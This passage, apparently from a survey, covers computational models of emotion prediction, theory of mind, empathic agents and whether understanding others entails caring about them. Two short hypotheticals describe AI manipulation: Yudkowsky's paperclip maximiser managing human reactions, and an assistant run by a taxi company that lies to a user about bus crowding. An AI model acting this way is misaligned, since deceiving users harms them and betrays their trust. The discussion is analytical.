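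The rules need a person's goals and expectations as input. In the food-truck experiments, Baker and colleagues inferred these from what a person did. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of inference with the rules. Its model uses a person's single choice to infer what they want and expect, then predicts how they will feel about the outcome.

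One study used a British game show, *Golden Balls*, in which two players decide what happens to a pot of money. Suppose Arthur and Bella are playing for $100,000. Each secretly chooses to split or to steal. If both split, each gets $50,000. If one steals and the other splits, the stealer gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of the audience, and both vehemently promise to split.

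No player ever earns more by splitting, yet real contestants split about half the time. They must therefore care about something besides money. Houlihan and colleagues assume that a player also dislikes ending up ahead of the other player and dislikes ending up behind, each to some degree. Leaving out some details, the value of a choice is:

EU(choice) = Σ P(other's choice) × [w₁ × money − w₂ × lead − w₃ × shortfall]

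The lead is how much more the player gets than the other player, and the shortfall is how much less. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ run from 0 to 1 and differ from person to person. (The full model also measures the money against what the player expected to win before seeing the pot, and uses a logarithm so that the second $50,000 matters less than the first.)

An example with invented weights shows how a choice reveals values. The pot is 10 units, and Arthur's weights are 0.5 for money, 0.6 for his lead and 0.2 for his shortfall. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bella will split.

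- Splitting is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 5) + 0.2 × (−0.2 × 10) = 1.6.
- Stealing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 10) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8.

Arthur splits. If he didn't mind taking more than Bella, stealing would be worth 4.0 and he would steal. He would also steal if he kept his values but thought she was only 20 per cent likely to split, because stealing would then be worth −0.2 and splitting −1.1. An observer who sees him split can conclude that he probably dislikes taking more than Bella and probably trusts her. The model computes these inferences by Bayesian inversion, as in the food-truck work.

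Arthur may split mainly to look generous to the audience. The full model therefore gives each player three more weights, for how much he cares what other people will conclude about each of his values. The simulated player predicts those conclusions by running the observer's inference himself.

Next comes the appraisal. The model compares what happened with what the player wanted and expected in four ways. Suppose Arthur splits and Bella steals:

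- **Achieved value:** he has no money and is 10 units behind, which is worth −2.0 to him.
- **Prediction error:** he expected 1.6, so the outcome is 3.6 worse than expected.
- **If the other player had chosen differently:** had Bella split, the outcome would have been worth 2.5, which is 4.5 better.
- **If he had chosen differently:** had he stolen too, the outcome would have been worth 0, which is 2.0 better.

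The model weights the last two comparisons by how likely the alternative was. It makes such comparisons separately for money, lead and shortfall, and some of them also for reputation. It also computes how surprising the other player's choice was, for a total of 19 appraisals per outcome.

The final step turns appraisals into emotions. Houlihan and colleagues learned a set of weights for this step from people's judgements, whereas Ortony and colleagues had written rules. The judgements came from 554 online observers, who watched two contestants negotiate and then judged eight games each. For every game, they saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot (from $2 to $207,365) and both players' choices, and rated how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief and joy.

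Each of the 20 emotions has its own pattern of learned weights, and the patterns make good sense. A player's gratitude increases with the money won and with how far it exceeds the expected amount. It also increases if the other player could have taken advantage of them and didn't. Envy depends on being further behind than expected, and on how much better things would have been if the other player had chosen differently.

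### How well the predictions match

For the test, Houlihan and colleagues invented 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google" or "City council member, about to start campaigning for State Senate". One group of observers rated what each player valued and expected, and the model used these ratings as its starting assumptions. A separate group of 1,512 observers predicted the players' emotions.

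The researchers also tested two simpler models. In one, the simulated players choose at random, so their choices reveal nothing about them. The other accounts only for money. The table shows each model's agreement with the observers, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also penalises predicted emotions that are too strong or too weak overall.

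| Model | All emotion predictions | How each player differs from a typical player |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Choices reveal nothing | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

High scores in the middle column are easy to reach, since even a model that learns nothing from the player's choice gets 0.762 by predicting that winners will be happier than losers. The last column matters more for a helper, which has to know how Alice in particular will react, and there the simpler models fail almost completely. For example, when the engineer and the council member had both split, observers thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of. The full model therefore predicted, as the observers did, that he would feel more envy if the other player stole.

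The money-only model fails on joy because, for a given pot, observers expected a player who split and took half to be about as happy as one who stole and took everything. Ong and colleagues had earlier built a model for lotteries that predicted eight emotions well from the amount won, the difference from the expected amount and the size of that difference. But lottery players make no decisions and have nobody to betray, and that model predicts the same emotions for everyone who gets the same result.

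Even 0.439 is only moderate agreement, partly because the observers disagreed about how particular players would feel. The model did better on the players they agreed about. The observers knew only each player's face and job, so some of what the model reproduces is stereotype.

More importantly, these numbers, like those from the food-truck experiments, measure agreement with observers, not whether the predictions were right, and no contestant was asked what they felt.

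Houlihan and colleagues mention a study by Scherer and Meuleman (2013) that came closer to testing real emotions. A classifier received human ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real-life events and had to pick which of 14 emotions the person had reported. It was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Appraisals evidently contain a lot of information about what people feel, but a helper that relied on them alone would often be wrong. It would also have to work out the appraisals itself.

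### Alice on an empty bus and on a full one

The same steps work for Alice. As before, an empty bus saves her 20 minutes of walking, and a panic attack on a full one is as bad for her as 300 extra minutes. If the assistant tells her that the bus is nearly empty and she becomes 95 per cent sure of it, boarding has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4 minutes, so she narrowly decides to try it. Ben, an invented commuter, has heard the same message, but for him a full bus is a nuisance equal to 5 minutes.

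| | Expected value | Bus is empty | Prediction error | Bus is full | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 20 | +16 | −300 | −304 |
| Ben | 18.75 | 20 | +1.25 | −5 | −23.75 |

If the bus is empty, Ben hardly notices, while Alice is relieved because the outcome could easily have been terrible. If the bus is full, Ben is annoyed and Alice is desperate. She would also have been 300 minutes better off walking, which suggests regret, and she boarded because of what the assistant told her, which suggests anger. A label such as "negative emotion" would cover both passengers on the full bus, so it would be nearly useless to a helper.

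The names of the emotions in this example come from the OCC rules. The weights that Houlihan and colleagues learned apply to a game show and probably wouldn't transfer to a bus. Their model also leaves out hope and fear, because it covers only emotions about outcomes the person already knows. That is a serious gap for Alice, whose main problem is the fear she feels before boarding, when nothing bad has happened yet. The OCC rule for fear covers this case, if somebody can supply the numbers it needs.

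Fear may also persist when a person's beliefs give no reason for it. Alice could see and sincerely believe that the bus is empty and still feel her heart race as the doors close. Phobias are often like this. A defender of appraisal theory can reply that she is making a second, automatic appraisal of the bus as dangerous, and this may be true. But the helper can't infer that appraisal from her stated beliefs, so it would have to learn it from her past reactions.

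### EM-2 and feelings as reasons

The game-show model calculates emotions as its last step and does nothing further with them. A helper needs to remember how Alice feels, reason from it and notice when it changes. *Engineering Kindness* (Mason, 2015) describes EM-2, a software agent meant to consider its own and others' feelings when it makes decisions.

EM-2 stores statements about feelings alongside ordinary facts. For Alice, the statements might be:

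- The bus is crowded.
- Alice is afraid of crowds.
- Alice feels anxious.
- The assistant feels concerned about Alice.

An agent can work out what another feels through what Mason calls affective inference, which uses common-sense knowledge about emotion. For example, it might use the rule that a person who is afraid of crowds and is standing in one normally feels anxious. The rule has exceptions, so the agent must be able to withdraw the conclusion if it learns something new.

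A truth-maintenance system, a standard component in older AI programs, keeps track of such conclusions by recording the reasons for each one. "Alice feels anxious" depends on "the bus is crowded", so if most of the passengers get off, the system withdraws both statements. Without these records, the assistant might keep comforting Alice about the crowd after it had gone.

Mason's Irrational Truth Maintenance System keeps the agent's memory consistent as feelings change. In EM-2, a feeling can itself be a reason for a conclusion. If Alice is panicking, the agent could conclude that she won't follow a complicated set of directions. This would help with a problem in the Bayesian models, which have no good way to represent how panic affects someone's planning. When feelings and facts conflict, EM-2 uses the agent's personality as well as logic to settle the conflict. Mason took inspiration from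 Vipassana, a Buddhist form of meditation in which people observe their own thoughts and feelings.

However, withdrawing a feeling as soon as its cause is gone is too simple a rule for real people. Alice may be shaky for an hour after the crowd has left. A program that models her would need rules for how feelings fade, and these would differ from person to person.

The statement "the assistant feels concerned about Alice" is an entry in memory that affects what the agent does next, such as checking on Alice before it reads out her email. Mason sets aside the question of whether the agent has feelings, and writes that the purpose of EM-2 is not to mimic empathy or consciousness.

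Mason's *Artificial Compassion* (2021) extends the design to robots. Most robots repeat a loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Mason's robot also keeps a model of itself and others, which it updates on every pass. A thinking component and a feeling component work on that model in parallel, and may repeat this several times until the model settles. Before acting, the robot considers how its action will affect people, including the effect of its tone of voice. If someone finds the action offensive, their complaint becomes input for the next pass.

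*Artificial Compassion* describes a design but includes no study with people, so it does not yet show that the design works. Labeling a box "feel" in a diagram can also leave most of the difficulty unexplained. The useful part of EM-2 is its record of the agent's reasons. An agent that records why it thinks Alice is anxious can explain its conclusion, and she can correct it.

### Empathic characters and robots

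Programmers began building appraisal into simulated characters long before EM-2. In *The Affective Reasoner* (1992), Elliott simulated a world of taxi drivers with personalities and emotions from 24 categories. The drivers expressed their emotions through actions, which other drivers reacted to as new events, and they learned about each other's emotional lives.

Other researchers wanted characters that responded to real people. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) surveyed this work in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* and described empathic agents as able to place themselves in someone's emotional situation and respond appropriately. The survey also covers agents designed to evoke empathy in users.

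*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews the history of empathy in robots and virtual agents since the early 1990s. Computers couldn't yet converse well, so designers relied on faces, voices and gestures. The robot Kismet couldn't speak a language, but it responded to people with its posture, face and tone of voice. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, an on-screen character, processed video, sound and speech in real time, and users preferred it to a version with a blank face and voice. In another study, people strongly preferred an empathic virtual health counsellor to a neutral one or to plain text.

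Many of these systems had one part that detected the user's emotion or its cause, a second that chose a response, and a third that expressed it. Appraisal models usually belonged to the second part. Some systems had no appraisal model and only matched the user's facial expression. People perceived affective empathy in Yalçın and DiPaola's character M-Path from its facial expressions alone, and adding words made no significant difference.

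An agent can also be good at expressing emotions but express the wrong one. A character called MAX played a game against people and cheered when they won, which the players found odd in an opponent. Still, they were most irritated when MAX showed no emotions, and their negative feelings decreased when it responded to their frustration with a calming gesture.

Most of these results concern whether people liked the agent, found it engaging or thought it behaved appropriately. They are good reasons to give a character an expressive face, but weak evidence that any of the characters understood how its users felt, because someone can enjoy a sympathetic nod from a program that is completely wrong about their feelings.

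Large language models have since taken over much of this work. They learn to produce empathic replies from huge amounts of text, without handwritten rules about goals and expectations. Lim and Yalçin find these replies impressive but point out that the models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the earlier systems. If an appraisal program wrongly concludes that Alice is angry, its designer can look up which goal or belief was responsible and fix it. With a language model, the designer first has to find out whether it represents her anger in any stable form. However, a language model can respond to the lost bus pass, the broken heel and the rude driver, which the designer of an appraisal program is unlikely to have listed.

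### Mixed, hidden and unfamiliar feelings

People often have several feelings at once. Alice may step off the bus relieved, proud and a little ashamed that she needed help with something so ordinary. A system that must pick one label can't capture this mix, which probably explains some of the classifier's mistakes on real-life events. Appraisal models handle mixed feelings naturally. The game-show model gives each of the 20 emotions its own intensity, so it can represent a player who steals the whole pot as both delighted and guilty.

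Hidden feelings are harder to infer, but here too an appraisal model does better than one that reads faces. If Alice's grandmother Rose can't hear a conversation but smiles and nods instead of asking people to speak up, software that reads her face will infer that she is having a lovely time. A helper that represents both her wish to follow the conversation and her inability to hear it will predict frustration. But it has to get that information from somewhere, and people who hide their feelings often hide the reasons as well. The game-show model partly addresses this with weights for reputation, which account for the possibility that a person may be acting for an audience. Expressions are still useful as evidence of what a person wanted or expected. Someone who smiles at an outcome probably wanted it, and if her eyes widen, she probably didn't expect it.

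People from different cultures may differ in what matters to them, such as how embarrassing it is to accept help in public, and a modeller can represent this by changing the weights on a person's goals. They may also differ in which combinations of appraisals they group and name as one emotion. Ortony and colleagues warn that the more finely a theory divides emotions, the more it becomes tied to one culture's view of the world. The 20 emotions in the game-show study are English words, and the weights that define them come from one pool of online observers. A helper that used those weights everywhere could misjudge what someone felt even if it knew what they wanted and expected.

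Animals are the most difficult case. A dog trembling on the crowded bus may be afraid of the crowd, cold or in pain. Its behaviour offers some clues, since a dog that pulls towards the door at every stop presumably wants to get off. But a dog can't report its emotions, so people would have to supply any labels used to train a model, and the model would learn what people *think* dogs feel. It's also unclear which appraisals a dog makes. It may well notice that something is worse than expected, but there is much less reason to think that it considers what would have happened if it had stayed at home.

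A helper can sometimes act without labeling what another agent feels. If a dog avoids crowded buses when it can, and calms down when it gets off one, crowded buses are probably bad for it. The helper can choose a less crowded bus without deciding whether the dog feels relief or has just stopped being afraid.

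## How much of another mind a bounded agent can afford to model

An agent needs only a very simple model of a trembling dog to choose a quiet bus for it. Helping Alice requires a richer model, because the agent has to represent what she believes about the second bus and possibly what she thinks of the agent's advice. Each addition to the model uses more of a bounded agent's limited time and memory.

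Modeling beliefs about beliefs can quickly increase the computation an agent needs. Alice may avoid the bus partly because she thinks that Ben, who rides it, thinks she makes a fuss. Suppose the helper has ten hypotheses about what Alice thinks, ten about what she thinks Ben thinks, and ten about what she thinks Ben thinks she thinks. Any hypothesis at one level can go with any at another, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and a fourth level of ten hypotheses would raise the total to 10,000.

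Ten hypotheses at each of three levels give a thousand combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. But ten is very few, since thirty yes-or-no questions already have about a billion possible sets of answers. With that many hypotheses at each level, there would be about 10²⁷ combinations. This is a worst case, because most of the combinations are absurd and a good program would skip them.

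### What is provably hard

Shvo and McIlraith's helper uses epistemic planning, which looks for a sequence of available actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), whether such a sequence exists is undecidable in general, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The problem is undecidable even when there are only two agents, like the helper and Alice, and their actions change only beliefs.

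*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the question stays undecidable even with simpler actions, which change no facts and have preconditions that mention only one level of belief, such as "Alice believes the bus is empty". The proof uses a puzzle about dominoes with strings of 0s and 1s on their top and bottom halves. The player can reuse dominoes and has to lay out a row in which the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, a domino with 0 over 01, followed by one with 11 over 1, spells 011 on both the top and the bottom. No program can tell for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists. Achilleos turns each domino into an action that adds its symbols to two chains of possible worlds, and further actions then remove matching symbols from the ends. A plan exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always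 answer the planning question could also solve the puzzle.

The question becomes decidable if the preconditions mention only facts, but the known limit on computing time then rises by an exponential for each level of belief in the goal. For a problem of size 10, one more level raises the limit from roughly 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand, to 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, a number with 309 digits. Planning is much easier if the only actions are announcements, such as telling Alice that the bus is empty, though no known method is always fast even then.

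Shvo and McIlraith's planner still solved Alice's commute, because the story has only a few facts and actions. But the proofs rule out a method that works for every problem, and they give designers good reason to expect trouble as the stories get longer.

Keeping track of someone's beliefs can be hard too. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, considered an observer who knows the starting situation, watches a series of events and then has to say whether a statement about somebody's beliefs is true. They proved that this task belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. They also found that the task is hard even with a single level of belief, although researchers often attribute the difficulty to nested beliefs.

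Tracking every possibility is manageable when there are few events and each could have gone only a few ways. With *e* possibilities per event and *u* events, the number of possible worlds can grow by a factor of up to eᵘ. Suppose a bus passes Alice every morning, and she either notices how full it is or doesn't. After five mornings the factor is 2⁵ = 32, and after twenty it is more than a million. So even a helper that ignores what Alice thinks about other people has to discard or merge old possibilities.

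### Tracking only what another agent knows

People predict each other's actions all day, so they probably take shortcuts. In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) worked out which shortcuts give the best predictions for a given amount of processing. They found that an observer with little capacity should often ignore what other people believe and record only which facts those people know. They call this factive mindreading. If Bob can see an apple on the table, the observer adds the tag "Bob knows this" to its own record of the apple instead of storing a copy of Bob's view of the table.

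*Factive theory of mind* (2021) argued that psychologists pay too much attention to false beliefs. It describes theory of mind as tracking how someone else understands the world and keeping this separate from one's own understanding.

The task that Quillien and Taylor-Davies simulated resembles the Sally–Anne test. An item goes into one of several boxes at random, and an actor may see this. Sometimes the item then moves without the actor noticing to a randomly chosen box, which can be the same one. An actor that saw the item go in picks that box about 90 per cent of the time, and an actor that saw nothing picks a box at random. An observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice.

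Because the observer can't process everything it sees, it compresses the scene into an internal label. The best way of doing so solves this problem:

maximise I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is what the observer could take in: which box the item started in, whether the actor saw it go in, and whether it moved later. Z is the label, Y is the actor's choice, and S is the item's current location. C limits how much of X the label can preserve. The goal is to find the label that most improves the predictions of an observer who already knows where the item is.

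The observer already keeps track of the item, perhaps because it wants to eat it, so S requires no extra resources. If the actor's belief is true, storing it separately would mostly duplicate S. In control simulations where S also required extra resources, factive mindreading did not emerge.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies used an algorithm to search for the best labels at each capacity instead of writing the labels themselves. At low capacity, it found two labels, which work like "knows" and "ignorant". With more capacity, it usually added a label for each box where the actor might believe the item to be, so with five boxes the number of labels jumps from two to seven.

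In the main experiments there were three boxes, the actor saw the item go in 20 per cent of the time, and the item moved 5 per cent of the time. The shares in this table follow from those numbers:

| Situation | Share of episodes | Where the actor tends to go | Low-capacity prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: the actor saw nothing | 80% | Any box | Any box |
| Knowledge: the actor saw the item, which stayed put | 19% | The item's box | The item's box |
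| False belief: the item moved to another box | 0.7% | The item's old box | Almost any box, with a slight lean towards the item's real location |
| Accidentally true belief: the item moved but ended up in the same box | 0.3% | The item's box | Almost any box |

An observer with twice the capacity gets all four situations right. But the low-capacity observer is wrong in only one episode in a hundred, so the extra labels would rarely improve its predictions.

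The bottom row is odd because the actor's belief is true, but the observer still can't use it. When the item moves unseen, the observer replaces the tag "knows" with "ignorant", and it doesn't restore the old tag when the item comes back. An observer with no capacity does better here because it always favours the item's real location.

Factive mindreading works best when unseen changes are rare, actors often miss things, and there are many possible beliefs to tell apart. Storing beliefs is worthwhile if false beliefs are common or the observer has spare capacity. Even then, if unseen changes are rare, the best policy is mostly to track whether the actor knows something, and to store a belief only when something has changed without the actor seeing it.

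The simulated errors match those of non-human primates quite well. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques can predict the actions of someone who knows where an item is, but not of someone whose belief about its location is true only by luck. In a false-belief test, non-human primates found every outcome about equally surprising, including a search in a box that had never held the item. Young children instead expect a search in the item's real location, and the model's slight lean in that direction is probably too small to explain this. Some studies report that infants and apes pass false-belief tests, but researchers dispute what those results mean.

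### A cheap way to track some false beliefs

Somebody who has never heard of toxins can still avoid a lot of bad food by its smell. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, looked for something that could do for beliefs what smell does for toxins. They start from two relations. A person *encounters* an object when it is close enough, well enough lit and unobstructed, which is roughly when she can perceive it. She *registers* the object at a place if that is where she last encountered it. Four principles link these relations to action:

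- People's movements are directed at goals.
- A person can't act on an object that she has never encountered.
- She succeeds only if she registers the object in its actual place.
- She acts as if the object were where she registers it.

Sally last encountered her marble in the basket, so she registers it there and will look there. An observer that tracks registration can pass the Sally–Anne test by recording only Sally, the marble and the basket, while a factive observer fails. Unlike a factive observer, it has to remember a location, but it doesn't have to work with full beliefs, which can contain other beliefs and combine with them in endless ways.

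This simplicity also limits what registration can represent. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore and doesn't realise that Charly and Samantha are the same person. Registration links Mitch to the person herself, whatever her name, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he registers Samantha there too. An observer that relies on registration can't explain why he keeps looking for Samantha.

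A helper that tracks only registrations also can't represent beliefs about "all" or "always", which is a problem in Alice's case. Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to cover properties other than location, so the helper could record that Alice registers the second bus as full and correctly predict that she will walk tomorrow. But Alice believes that the bus is *always* full. If the helper shows her the bus when it's empty, the helper will replace "full" with "empty" in its record and expect her to ride from then on, even though she may well think she caught the bus on a lucky day.

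Adults may use both a simple tracker and a full model. In one experiment, they took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker had a false belief about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests that they track some beliefs automatically. But they are also slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than one about the facts, so they apparently hadn't worked out the belief in advance. An artificial helper could likewise run a simple tracker that needs little computation all the time and keep a full model in reserve, but it would need a good way to decide when to use the full model. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, criticize research for concentrating on whether people have such abilities and neglecting how they perform when using them.

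### Feelings as a guide when reasoning runs out

Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon (2019), in *Deliberative and Affective Reasoning*, propose another shortcut. When a social situation is too complicated to reason through, an agent can rely on the feelings that people in a culture share about roles and actions. The three researchers estimate that an agent modelling ten types of people with ten possible behaviours each, including how they interact, would face 100 factorial combinations, a number with 158 digits.

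BayesAct rates each role or action by how good, how powerful and how active people feel it to be, on a scale from −4.3 to 4.3. In a survey of 1,742 people in the United States, a doctor scored 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for power and 0.2 for activity. If one doctor talks down to another, the second doctor's power drops to −0.1 in that situation. The gap between 3.0 and −0.1 predicts that she will look exasperated and suggests that her colleague could remedy this by making up with her, without either doctor needing a theory of what the other believes.

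BayesAct also has a detailed model of the situation, which it combines with the shared feelings using Bayes' rule. The detailed model dominates when its predictions are certain, and the shared feelings have more influence as those predictions become less certain.

Shared expectations about how people in particular roles treat each other can stop the regress of beliefs about beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better when neither betrays than when both do. A player could spend a long time working out what the other expects her to expect. According to *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), a BayesAct agent that sees itself and the other player as friends will lean towards cooperating, because that is closer to how friends treat each other. This shortcut works only if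 others use it too. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) notes that agents who share these expectations and know each other's roles can skip long-term predictions, but have to return to slower reasoning when the expectations fail.

Alice's assistant could use shared feelings to judge that it should be gentle on a bad morning, even if it can't work out the cause. Hoey and colleagues suggest a similar use in dementia care. A mother may not recognise her son but still remember how talking to him should feel, and a carer might do better to ask a former teacher questions than to give her directions. These ideas are sensible, but the paper reports no trial of them.

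But the assistant can't work out from three numbers which bus is empty. The ratings are also averages, and the average person doesn't dread a full bus. Hoey and colleagues argue that an agent guided by its group's feelings will make moral decisions that the group accepts. That acceptance would do little to help Alice if the group regards people with panic disorder as weak, because the agent would pick up that attitude too.

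### When the saving harms the recipient

A factive helper knows that the second bus is nearly empty and can record that Alice doesn't know this. It would record the same about someone who had never thought about the bus, so it cannot tell that Alice is wrong about it.

Often this simplification does no harm. If the helper tells Alice that the bus is nearly empty, and she trusts it, the message corrects her mistake just as it would fill a gap in her knowledge. The simplification matters when a mistaken person needs different help from an ignorant one. Someone with no opinion about the bus will probably take the helper's word, but Alice is sure that it's always full, so she may need to see a photograph of the empty seats. If she ignores the message and keeps walking, a factive helper can't represent the false belief that explains why.

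The opposite mistake, treating a false belief as ignorance, is more dangerous. Suppose Alice rides the second bus every day and has learned to expect it to be empty, but one morning a school trip fills it. A passenger unsure how full the bus is will probably look through the windows before getting on. Alice feels sure it's empty, so she may get on without looking. A helper that models her only as ignorant might assume she will check, and so not warn her.

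Here the helper could at least notice that the bus has filled up since Alice last saw it, and use that as a cue to model her belief. In the original story it never saw how she came to think the bus was always full, so it has no such cue and must rely on her behaviour or ask her.

The box task also leaves out who pays for a wrong prediction. It counts all episodes by how often they occur, whatever the consequences. A helper saves its own computing power, but Alice has the panic attack. Suppose, as in the box task, that she has a relevant false belief on one morning in 150, and that each one would cost her the equivalent of 300 minutes. That averages 2 minutes per morning. (For people who need help, one in 150 is probably too low, since being mistaken is a common reason for needing it.)

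If a fuller model would prevent all of that harm, and running it takes the helper the equivalent of half a minute per morning, it is worth running when λ × 2 > 0.5, or λ > 0.25, where λ is the weight the helper gives to Alice's outcomes. If λ is below 0.25, the helper does better by its own standards when it doesn't find out what she believes.

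## Whether understanding others is enough to care about them

That calculation took λ as given. Some philosophers would object that a helper with a low λ can't have fully understood Alice's fear. On their view, nobody can fully grasp another's suffering without wanting it to stop, so a designer who gave the helper that understanding wouldn't need to add concern separately.

### From representing suffering to wanting it to stop

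The argument has four premises:

1. To understand another's suffering fully, one must represent what it is like for the sufferer, as well as what caused it and what the sufferer will do next.
2. Suffering includes a desire that it stop.
3. To represent a desire fully, one must have a matching desire of the same strength.
4. Someone who wants another's suffering to stop will try to relieve it, unless something interferes.

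If all four are true, a person who looks on unmoved has missed something about what they are looking at.

The second and third premises come from the philosopher R. M. Hare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he distinguished pain, which a person can be indifferent to if slight, from suffering, which includes a desire to escape it. He also held that someone who doesn't feel another's preference as intensely as the other person does has "not fully represented his situation".

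But even Hare didn't think this leads directly to kindness. The observer acquires a preference about a hypothetical case, such as "if I were Alice, with her fear, let me not be pushed onto a full bus". To get from there to helping Alice, the observer must also ask what *ought* to happen, which for Hare means choosing a principle that applies whoever's position one is in. Anyone can avoid this step by declining to think in moral terms, so a helper could represent Alice's fear as fully as Hare requires and still do nothing about it.

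The philosopher Colin Marshall offers a more direct defence in his book *Compassionate Moral Realism*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In one example, two walkers, Rahman and Rupert, come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. Both know that the wombat is in pain, but the sight pains Rahman and moves him to help, while Rupert watches with cool curiosity. Marshall argues that only Rahman is "in touch" with the wombat's pain, roughly as someone who sees a red rose is in touch with its redness and a colour-blind person who has only heard about it is not. Marshall (2016), in *Lockean Empathy*, also draws on John Locke's view that our idea of a shape resembles the shape itself, whereas our idea of a colour resembles nothing in the object. Marshall argues that being pained by someone's pain resembles that pain as the idea of a shape resembles the shape.

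To explain why being in touch with pain would make anyone act, Marshall uses a theory that pain is a kind of command. On this theory, the wombat's pain amounts to "change this state in your foot", and Rahman's to "change that state in that foot". An experience without the command would lack what makes pain painful, so Rupert can't have the full experience without being moved to act.

The reviewer doubts that understanding another's pain is enough to make someone care, partly because of a third walker, Ruphurt. When Ruphurt sees the trapped wombat, he feels excruciating pain in his own leg, though he knows the leg is fine. His pain is much more like the wombat's than Rahman's is, but it gives him no urge to free the animal. Marshall replies that Ruphurt's pain is about his own leg, not the wombat. The reviewer sees no reason why Ruphurt couldn't also believe that the wombat feels this way,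 and so understand its pain better than Rahman does without wanting to help. The fourth premise also has a gap, because a drug could stop someone from acting on their compassion without stopping them from feeling it or reducing their understanding.

There is also some doubt about whether people work this way. The reviewer cites studies in which the emotions that lead people to help are often slightly pleasant, and later brain research that found little overlap between the circuits for one's own pain and those for pain at someone else's.

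A defender can make the conclusion true by definition by counting a representation as full only if it motivates the agent. But then the argument doesn't apply to the models in the previous sections, because their representations are never full in this sense. A helper that stores "undesirability 10" next to "crowded bus" can predict that Alice will walk. Perhaps it doesn't fully understand her fear, but it understands enough to use that fear to help or harm her.

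### Prediction without shared feeling

In *Sympathetic Minds* (Read the Sequences), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the link between understanding and caring is a peculiarity of how human brains work. Other minds are too complicated for us to work out from scratch the way we might a car, so we make our own similar brains imitate them and see what happens. Once our ancestors could do this, it was a short evolutionary step to wincing when a relative winces, which is a good general-purpose motive for helping relatives and allies.

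An AI can build a separate model of a person, perhaps using different algorithms from its own, and keep the model's states separate from its own states. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips but which needs human cooperation to do so. It would model people's likely reactions and do whatever made them view it favourably, which might include smiling.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky says he is unsure whether sympathy is people's default. But the case against the third premise doesn't depend on that story. It requires only that an agent could predict feelings without having them, and the programs that Baker and Houlihan and their colleagues built already do this on a small scale.

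*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) calls any agent with beliefs about another's mental state "empathetic", but warns that such an agent may use those beliefs to manipulate or deceive. Suppose a taxi company ran Alice's assistant. It would need the same model of her as a helpful assistant would, including her fear of crowds and her false belief about the second bus. It could then get her to take a taxi by telling her each morning that the bus looks especially full.

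### How far understanding and concern separate in people

Experiments on people give the argument some support. Psychologists often ask participants either to imagine how a distressed person feels or to stay objective, and then measure their concern. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane et al., 2020) combines 177 results from 85 papers. It focuses on experiments that also had a group given neither instruction, because only these show whether imagining the person's feelings raises concern or staying objective lowers it.

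People told to stay objective felt less concern for the other person than people given no instructions, but people told to imagine the other's feelings did not feel significantly more. In one experiment, people without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people told to stay objective still rated theirs at 5.07.

Most people who learn of a single victim seem to start caring without being asked, and to care somewhat less if they try not to think about the victim's feelings. So attention to another's feelings contributes to concern, at least among the subclinical adults, mostly students, who took part. But deliberately trying to understand the victim adds little, which suggests that concern doesn't simply grow with understanding. All of these results are self-reports, and people may well report more concern than they feel.

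In some people, understanding others and caring about them are more clearly separate. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) found that damage to one frontal area of the brain impaired emotional empathy and damage to another impaired cognitive empathy, so a person can lose either and keep the other. Psychopathy is the usual example of intact perspective-taking with little concern for the other person, a combination some researchers call "dark" empathy. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) mention research linking certain psychopathic traits to weaker structure in the uncinate fasciculus, a tract of nerve fibres, but they treat the similarity to their own program as a coarse analogy.

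Marshall could reply that a psychopath knows *that* his victim is terrified without being in touch with the terror. That may be true, but it doesn't protect the victim.

### A weight for the other player's points

Researchers can set how well an artificial agent understands others separately from how much it cares about them, which is hard to do with people. Albarracin and colleagues built agents like this and had pairs of them play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

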